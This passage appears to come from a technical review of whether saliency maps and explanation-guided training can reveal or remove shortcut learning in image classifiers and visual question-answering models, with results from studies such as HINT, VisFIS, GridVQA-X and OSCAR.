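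Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on others, as in the move from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 2). They regard this mainly as a failure to find and mark every shortcut. Marks that are too large suppress real evidence as well as the shortcut. Enlarging the marks did the most damage of the four kinds of error the researchers tested.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that experts should mark the right evidence instead of the wrong evidence, and that training should act on the network's internal features instead of its saliency map. Their method alternates between two steps. One trains the whole network on the labels. The other feeds the network a copy of the picture with everything outside the marked evidence blacked out, and trains an added layer to make the full picture's features resemble the copy's. They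 separate the steps because the gradients of a label loss and a map loss can partly cancel each other.

They tested this on simple drawings and on photographs of two similar bird species. When they planted coloured or plain squares as shortcuts in the training pictures, their networks were the most accurate on test pictures without the squares. In another experiment, they trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from cats, with round heads, and then showed them triangles and circles alone. With 50 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 58.7%, those with the Ross penalty 61.6%, and those with aligned features 77.2%. With 1,000 drawings, the scores were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%.

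These results support using experts' marks in training, but they are evidence against the Ross penalty, which rarely beat training on labels alone in this study. Tao and Shokri consider many saliency maps unreliable, so they judged their networks by accuracy on new kinds of pictures, and their results therefore provide little evidence about the maps.

The benefit also appears in graph neural networks. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) reports that supervising explanations generally improved accuracy on data without the shortcut. On one dataset, most networks performed near chance without this supervision and improved substantially with it.

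### Better maps without better predictions, and the reverse

Earlier studies had given reasons for doubt. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected a network that generalised better to have a map closer to what experts had marked. Generalisation and the map did improve together in an artificial task, where the network had to count crosses and ignore a box in the corner, but not on chest X-rays.

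For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, they combined X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of them, then reversed the proportions for testing. For the other, detecting pneumonia, they did the same with the direction the X-ray was taken from. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, followed by the overlap between the gradient map and the expert's region.

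| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC, overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| X-rays with the outside scrambled | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores wherever that gradient falls outside the region. ActDiff trains the network to produce similar internal features for the X-ray and for a copy scrambled outside the region, without constraining the map. In the last row, the network is simply trained on the scrambled copies.

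GradMask gave the best maps for pneumonia, but its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. For the enlarged heart, training on scrambled copies gave the highest AUC, although the maps marked the patients' shoulders more than before. When source and disease were unrelated, GradMask still improved the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. After these results, Viviano and colleagues doubted whether saliency maps could diagnose poor generalisation.

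With GradMask, the pneumonia score rose from 0.20 to 0.49, which suggests that the network relied less on the view but did not learn to recognise pneumonia. The test data reversed the link between view and disease, so a network that relied on the view would score well below 0.5, while one that stopped using the view but learned nothing else would score about 0.5.

The poor results for the Ross penalty may have a partly mathematical explanation. With two classes, one of which has probability p and a raw score z₁ against z₀ for the other, the gradient in its second term works out as

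$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial (z_1-z_0)}{\partial x_d}$$

This is zero when p = 0.5, however strongly the marked pixels affect the scores. The penalty is therefore weakest when the model is undecided, which is when a shortcut can most easily change its answer. GradMask penalises the score difference directly, so it avoids this problem.

Viviano and colleagues also suggest why regions drawn by experts may fail to control a network. A convolutional filter that learns a pattern inside the region can respond to it outside, and the region itself may contain a shortcut. They caution that their medical datasets were small and that their training and test data differed greatly. Overlap with the expert's region measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, so the odd-looking maps of networks that generalised well may have been faithful or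 misleading.

### When random marks work as well

The Debiased-CAM studies had no control trained to match random maps. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a similar control on networks that answer questions about pictures. They used a dataset in which the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and testing, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly.

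HINT, one of the methods tested, trains the network so that its gradients rank image regions by importance as people do.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 40.1% |
| HINT, people's marks | 48.2% |
| HINT, people's marks inverted | 48.0% |
| HINT, random marks | 48.1% |
| No marks, with a penalty on every answer | 48.9% |

A second method gave the same pattern. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss worked by disrupting training, which made the networks forget the usual answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and people's marks. To test this, they dropped the marks and added a term that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero on just 1% of the training data. This did slightly better than HINT. On a related dataset where the usual answers stayed the same, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

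People's marks improved the maps more than inverted or random marks did. Even so, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers had their largest gradient in one of the three regions that people considered most relevant. The content of the marks affected the maps but not accuracy.

### When plausible maps go with right answers

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) aimed to pass the same control in *VisFIS*, with a method that combines four training goals. The network should answer correctly from the important regions alone, have low confidence when it sees only unimportant ones, give unimportant regions little attribution, and produce a map that resembles people's marks. Only the last two goals act on the map, while the first two change the network's input.

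On CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial scenes, again with a shift in the usual answers, VisFIS raised accuracy from 36.8% with labels alone to 43.8%. Random marks lowered accuracy to 33.3%, so the content of the marks mattered this time. Part of the gain didn't need marks, since training on randomly chosen regions reached 39.1%. The map-matching goal alone reached 41.6%, the best result here for a loss on the map itself. With a stronger network that started at 73.8%, the full method gained only about one point.

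The maps' average rank correlation with people's marks, a measure of plausibility, fell from 0.29 to 0.23 under VisFIS, even as accuracy rose. Across all the networks trained on these scenes, average plausibility had a correlation of only 0.14 with accuracy, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

Ying and colleagues found a much clearer pattern in individual answers. They grouped four million predictions by the faithfulness of their maps, measured by how the network's confidence changed when it kept or lost the regions the map ranked highest. Among the most faithful maps, the network was correct about 90% of the time when the map matched people's marks best, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched them worst. Among the least faithful maps, how well the map matched people's marks had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

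This helps explain why better-looking maps had been a poor guide in earlier studies. A plausible map is evidence of a sound answer only if the map is faithful, and training a network to produce plausible maps doesn't show that it is. Ying and colleagues point out that the pattern is a correlation, and their networks worked with pre-selected regions instead of pixels. They also found that several tests of whether a network used the right regions predicted its accuracy on shifted data no better than its ordinary accuracy did. To know how a network will perform without the shortcut, a developer therefore still has to test it on shifted data.

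### When the map moves further than the model

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four VisFIS goals separately, using pictures with shortcuts they controlled. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. In the training data the shortcut matched the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, and in the main test it was random.

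Training on the clothing alone, with the rest of the picture filled with the average colour, raised accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two goals that act on the map raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. These accuracy gains are generous estimates because the researchers chose the strength of each goal by its accuracy on the same test pictures. A vision transformer gave similar results, with less room for improvement.

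The maps may have improved more than the predictions partly because of the form of the penalty. Dembinsky and colleagues rescale each map before penalising it, so only the share of attribution outside the clothing counts. For example, if the gradients add up to 1 on the clothing and 3 on the coloured square, 75% of the attribution is outside. If training raises the clothing's total to 9 and leaves the square's at 3, the share outside drops to 25%, but changing the square still moves the score as much as before. The Ross penalty would not have fallen, because it uses the size of the gradients.

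The tint covers the clothing as well as the background, so a network can rely on the tint even when its map highlights only the clothing, the region it is supposed to use. A region drawn on the picture therefore can't separate use of the tint from use of the clothing itself. Training on the clothing alone helped less with the tint than with the other shortcuts, since cutting out the background leaves the tint on the clothing.

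The researchers also compared six saliency methods. The improvement was strongest in gradient maps, which training had acted on, and in closely related maps. It was weaker and less consistent in occlusion maps and two other kinds made by hiding parts of the picture. One would expect this if training had changed the gradients more than it changed the network's dependence on the square or the background.

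Combining all four goals gave the most revealing result when the coloured square had matched the label in 95% of pictures. Accuracy improved when the shortcut was absent. The networks did better when shown only the clothing and worse when shown only the square, and their maps shifted substantially towards the clothing. Yet the maps did worse on a faithfulness test that, like Brocki and Chung's, removes pixels from both ends of the ranking.

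Training on pictures with parts filled in probably doesn't explain the whole drop in this score. It could have changed the score by itself, since the test also fills in the pixels it removes, but a version of the test that added noise instead led to broadly the same conclusions. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the networks had come to rely more on the clothing, but that their maps had shifted towards it even further. The original maps had scored well because they marked the square, which the original networks relied on.

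## Can saliency methods tell a model that uses a shortcut from one that does not?

Dembinsky and colleagues could see that the maps had changed more than the networks had because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. Planted shortcuts also let researchers test a saliency method before a developer relies on it. They train one model on pictures with the shortcut and another on pictures without it, confirm from the predictions that only the first uses it, and compare the two models' maps. If a method gives both models nearly the same map, it can't show a developer whether retraining has stopped a model from using the shortcut.

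### One model with the shortcut, one without

Adebayo and colleagues built such pairs for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images in the "pre-puberty" class.

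They confirmed each model's status with a spurious score. Take the pictures that lack the shortcut and that the model does not assign to the shortcut's class j, add the shortcut to each, and count how many the model now assigns to j:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction with shortcut} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it} \neq j\big)$$

If pasting the tag onto 200 hand X-rays changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class. The comparison therefore leaves out models with intermediate scores, such as 0.4, although debiasing often only partly removes a model's reliance on a shortcut.

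They then used structural similarity to compare maps in three ways. The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) tests whether the shortcut model's map marks the shortcut when the picture contains it. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) covers the harder case, where a developer doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at pictures without it. The false alarm measure (FAM) tests whether a clean model's map looks like a shortcut model's map when the shortcut is present. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

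| Measure | Maps compared | Desired value | Tag: plain gradient | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: plain gradient | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Shortcut model's map and an ideal map marking only the shortcut | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | Both models' maps, shortcut absent | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| FAM | Both models' maps, shortcut present | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

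SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave figures close to those for plain gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can confirm a visible shortcut that the developer already suspects, provided the developer examines pictures that contain the shortcut and computes the map for the class it pushes the model towards. They found the maps unreliable for background blur, even when they knew about it, and ineffective for any shortcut the developer doesn't know about. They also warn that the maps can suggest a model uses a shortcut when it doesn't.

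### How much do two clean models differ?

The CCM results don't fit that conclusion easily. On the scale Adebayo and colleagues use, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so a CCM of 0.37 means the two models' maps looked quite different even on X-rays without a tag. By this measure, the difference should have given the developer some cause for concern.

But the tag may not have caused this difference. Two clean models trained from different random seeds also produce different maps, as they did in the medical imaging study of Inception v3 networks. If the similarity between two clean models were 0.37, the tag would have had no measurable effect on these maps, whereas if it were 0.80, the effect would have been large. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, enough to calculate this baseline, but they don't report it.

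Other figures in the table have the same problem. The CCM for plain gradients is lower for blur than for the tag, which would make blur easier to notice, but judging by K-SSD, the maps hardly mark it. Guided backpropagation has a high CCM for both shortcuts, but its maps also change little when researchers randomise a network's weights, so it might produce similar maps for any two networks.

As a baseline for the false alarms, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the *clean* model's map of a tagged picture with the ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful saliency method should give the shortcut model a much higher score than the clean model on this comparison.

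| Task (tag) | Plain gradient: shortcut model | Plain gradient: clean model | Guided backpropagation: shortcut model | Guided backpropagation: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the clean model's plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the model that relied on it. A developer who saw only a score of 0.71 might take it as proof of the shortcut. But the clean model's scores don't prove that its maps marked the tag, because the ideal map is blank almost everywhere and shared blank areas raise structural similarity. Since this effect raises both models' scores, the gap between them is more informative than either score alone. This gap is widest for guided backpropagation, which complicates the case for ruling that method out because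 of its results on randomised networks.

### Can people tell?

Similarity scores don't measure whether a person would notice anything, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

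| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a class responds to something the user names in advance, such as stripes. Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they had concept scores and the researchers had told them what to suspect.

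The saliency maps helped somewhat. Unwarned participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, a difference that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But a 3 is well short of a rejection, and the warning did not lower it. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. Participants who were warned but saw no explanation rated the clean model below the shortcut model, which probably reflects chance.

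### Training a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain evidence of a shortcut that neither people nor similarity scores detect. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from a map whether the explained model uses the shortcut.

For each shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, all from different starting weights. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on maps of new pictures from the remaining 60 models. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This design deals with the missing baseline, because differences among the models that don't use the shortcut don't help the classifier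 with models it wasn't trained on.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the two kinds of model are equally common and the classifier's loss is measured in bits, the lowest loss that any classifier can reach is

$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\text{maps of clean models},\ \text{maps of shortcut models})$$

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of maps have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions do not overlap. The best possible loss is therefore one bit when the distributions are identical, the same as for a coin toss. Real classifiers seldom get close enough to the minimum loss for their own loss to be a good estimate of it, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

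To check the older measures, they made artificial maps. One set was ideal, with the stripe marked for shortcut models and the object marked for clean ones, and another was pure noise. CCM was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished the two. The classifier's accuracy was 82% on the ideal maps and 51% on the noise. Accuracy on the ideal maps was below 100% because some pictures had no stripe and came from a class never paired with one, and the ideal maps for those pictures were the same for both kinds of model.

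They then used real Integrated Gradients maps for two datasets of simple computer-drawn pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid shapes in a coloured room). The table gives the classifier's accuracy. "Unrelated pictures" lack the shortcut and belong to classes that never appeared with it in training.

| Shortcut | dSprites: all pictures | dSprites: unrelated pictures | 3dshapes: all pictures | 3dshapes: unrelated pictures |
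|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

CCM was above 0.8 in all these experiments, which counts as high similarity on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. Maps can therefore contain traces of the shortcut even when CCM is high.

It is less clear that the classifier detected reliance on the shortcut. It was almost always right on maps of unrelated pictures from 3dshapes, even though Cardozo and colleagues found no sign of that reliance in them that a person would recognise. The classifier could have used any regular difference that the two kinds of training left in the maps, such as a faint texture. The method would also be hard for a developer to apply, because someone has to know the shortcut to train a hundred models that use it. The shortcut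 was therefore unknown only to a person looking at the maps. A debiased model belongs to neither group, so it might have stopped using the shortcut but still produce maps with a texture that the classifier learned to associate with shortcut models.

### Shortcuts that combine a picture and a question

Researchers have since applied the paired design to models that answer questions about pictures, which can take a shortcut in how they connect the question to the picture. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many red squares are to the left of the blue circle?" In one training set, every red square was to the left of the circle, so a model could answer correctly by counting all the red squares. The other set included red squares elsewhere, which made that strategy fail. They trained the same network design on each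 set.

The difference between the models is clear from their predictions. The shortcut model answered every question correctly on its own kind of picture, but only 49% on pictures with the extra squares. On those, it still got every question right that only asked for red squares, and it did worst when a question combined several positions. For example, in sparse grids it correctly answered only 8% of counting questions that identified two reference objects by colour and shape.

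Belsare and colleagues measured what share of each map's total value fell on the correct objects (the squares to be counted and the blue circle). MultiViz, a gradient-based method, scored about 0.44 for both the clean model and the shortcut model. MultiSHAP, which estimates how pairs of image patches and words jointly affect the answer, scored 0.616 for the clean model and 0.689 for the shortcut model. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the methods can't distinguish spatial reasoning from the shortcut.

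These averages are weak support for that conclusion, because each model received a different kind of picture. Suppose a picture has only four red squares, all left of the circle. A faithful map of the shortcut model could put all its value on those squares and get a perfect score of 1, since the shortcut's evidence is also the correct evidence. If the picture also has two red squares on the right, and a map of the clean model gives equal value to all six squares and the circle, that map scores 5/7, or about 0.71. So even a good method might give the shortcut model a higher score.

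A fairer test would give both models the same picture, with red squares on both sides, and compare how much of each map falls on the squares that don't count. Belsare and colleagues propose this test as the standard for a faithful method. They also found that MultiSHAP marked those squares for the *clean* model, which is better evidence for their conclusion. A developer who saw such a map would suspect the model was ignoring position, although its answers proved it wasn't.

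### Maps that mark a feature the model never learned

A clean model's map can also highlight something that was absent from all its training pictures. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained a network to tell circles from squares, then added a bright pixel to the top left corner of the squares in the test pictures only, so the network could not have learned it as a shortcut. Several saliency methods still highlighted the pixel, and Integrated Gradients also highlighted one added to a photograph of a dog.

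Tan and colleagues call this explanatory inversion: the method justifies the answer after the fact, by marking whatever goes along with it. They measure it with a score that combines R, how closely changes in the map follow changes in the output, and F, the average effect of hiding each feature, weighted by the map:

$$\text{inversion score} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}$$

Adding the pixel raised the score for Integrated Gradients from 44.0% to 54.4%. The paper also proposes a correction that lowers the values of features whose scores are unstable under small changes. The correction reduced inversion overall, but with Integrated Gradients on these pictures, the pixel still raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 10.3 before the correction.

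The score is a doubtful measure of unfaithfulness. R penalizes a map for changing in step with the output, which a faithful map often should. F can also be higher for a less accurate map. If hiding two pixels lowers the output by 0.4 and 0.2, a map of (0.4, 0.2) is exactly right, but its F is (0.16 + 0.04)/0.6 ≈ 0.33. A map that puts everything on the first pixel is less accurate but gets 0.4.

The highlighted pixel may reflect a real sensitivity, because a network's filters process bright spots wherever they occur, so it can respond to a feature it never learned to use. Integrated Gradients can give the pixel a score only if the output changes with that pixel somewhere between the baseline and the picture. An experiment like the spurious score could test this by adding the pixel to pictures of circles and checking whether the output moves towards "square". If it does, the map has correctly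 shown a sensitivity, although not one that came from a shortcut in the training data. A bright spot on a tag therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to rely on the tag.

### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

The methods so far judge maps one picture at a time or by how much they differ. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, ask in which *direction* the maps differ. Their method, OSCAR, looks for a shortcut linked to a known attribute, such as gender in a classifier for hair colour, and uses three networks:

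- the network under audit;
- a reference network trained for the same task on data balanced by gender;
- an attribute network trained on the balanced data to predict gender itself.

OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions within each picture, and takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. This gives one ranking per network. If the audited network uses gender, its ranking should differ from the reference network's ranking in the same way as the attribute network's does. Achara and colleagues measure this with a partial correlation, which removes whatever the reference can explain. With r_AB for the correlation between the audited and attribute networks, and r_AC and r_BC for their correlations with the reference, it equals

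$$\frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

For example, all three networks may ignore the background, which makes their rankings similar for an uninteresting reason. If r_AC is 0.8 and r_BC is 0.7, the partial correlation between A and B, controlling for C, is about 0.09 when r_AB is 0.6 and 0.56 when r_AB is 0.8.

This partly solves the problem with CCM. Changing the seed may alter a network's maps a lot, but there is no obvious reason it should shift them towards the regions that reveal gender. Achara and colleagues report that their correlations are stable across seeds.

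They tested OSCAR on hair colour in CelebA, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with gender or sex as the attribute each time. The most biased CelebA training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 non-blond men, but only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. Across the three datasets, the partial correlations for heavily biased networks were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added pictures from the rare groups, up to 2,000 from each, the partial correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for CelebA, while accuracy on the worst group improved. This series of models includes the partly biased ones that Adebayo and colleagues left out, so it is more relevant to debiasing than a comparison of two extremes.

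OSCAR also appears to distinguish networks that use an attribute from those that only encode it. A simple classifier predicted gender almost equally well from the internal features of the most biased CelebA network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (0.972), even though their worst-group accuracy differed greatly.

The p-values are less reliable than the correlations. Achara and colleagues calculate them by shuffling the regions, as if each were independent. But a Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 has only 49 cells for a picture of this size, and enlarging it gives neighbouring regions similar values, so the p-values are probably too small. OSCAR also needs attribute labels, roughly aligned pictures and enough balanced data to train the reference. A developer who has all these can measure accuracy for each group directly, as Achara and colleagues do to confirm that their networks are biased. OSCAR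 mainly adds an indication of where the shortcut might be.

### When the shortcut varies from picture to picture

A single ranking for the whole dataset can miss a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the partial correlation for each picture and record how much each region contributes to it. They repeat this with the reference and attribute networks swapped to get a second map, which shows the regions that support the proper task. A clustering method then sorts the pairs of maps into recurring patterns, eight in most of their experiments.

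The patterns helped find errors. Achara and colleagues used half of a balanced test set to learn which patterns went with mistakes, then used those patterns to pick the 20% of pictures in the other half that seemed most likely to be misclassified. Across five datasets, these pictures accounted for well over 20% of the errors. For one pattern in CelebA, the classifier was wrong on nine of the ten most typical pictures. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair.

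To test what caused the errors, the researchers also covered parts of the pictures. Covering the regions that contributed most to the task reduced accuracy more than covering random regions in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network design. Covering the regions that contributed most to the shortcut had weak and inconsistent effects. It narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups for chest X-rays, as expected if the networks had relied on those regions, but widened it for birds on land or water backgrounds.

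Part of the explanation may be how the method defines a contribution. It multiplies two networks' departures from what the third network's ranking would predict, so the product is positive when both rank a region unusually high or both rank it unusually low. A region can therefore be highlighted on the shortcut map because neither the audited network nor the attribute network uses it, and covering such a region should have little effect. Achara and colleagues point out this ambiguity and also caution that covered pictures are unlike those the networks were trained on.

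### Reading a map before and after debiasing

A developer who compares a model's saliency maps before and after debiasing also has a pair of models, but doesn't yet know whether the debiased model still uses the shortcut. The paired studies suggest several additions that would make this comparison more informative.

Tests of saliency methods should use images that contain the shortcut and maps for the class it favours. On hand X-rays without a tag, there is no tag for the map to highlight, even if the model depends on one. The map might still be unusual in some subtle way, but so far only a classifier trained on many models has detected this reliably.

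The developer also needs to measure, as baselines, how much the maps differ between copies of the original model trained from different seeds and how much they change after equally long fine-tuning without debiasing. If debiasing changes the maps no more than these baselines, the change is not evidence that debiasing worked. If it changes them much more, the developer can check whether the maps shifted away from the shortcut or changed in some other way.

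Before relying on a saliency method, the developer can check that it distinguishes between models whose dependence on a shortcut is known. To get such models, they can plant a similar shortcut in the training data at several strengths, train a model on each version, and use the spurious score to confirm how much each model depends on the shortcut. If the share of the saliency map that falls on the tag doesn't rise with the score, that share is of little use for judging the debiased model.

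The spurious score should also accompany the debiased model's maps. If debiasing lowers the spurious score from 0.90 to 0.40 and the tag disappears from the map, the map is misleading, because the tag still changes two predictions in five. If the spurious score falls to 0.05 but the map still marks the tag, the mark could be a false alarm like those clean models produced in these studies. It could also be correct, because a tag can shift the class score without changing which class comes first. Recording the change in the class score as well as the number of changed predictions would distinguish these two cases.

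Saliency methods need a harder test when models are trained with map supervision. The clean and biased models in these studies all learned from labels alone or, in GridVQA-X, from labels and object locations, and none was trained against the saliency method under test. A method that exposes an ordinary shortcut model may miss one that learned to keep its map off the tag. The developer could train such a model by penalising attribution to the tag while rewarding the same predictions as the original shortcut model, then confirm that its spurious score is still high. If its maps look as clean as those of the debiased model, the developer can't use the saliency method to tell which of the two has stopped using the tag.
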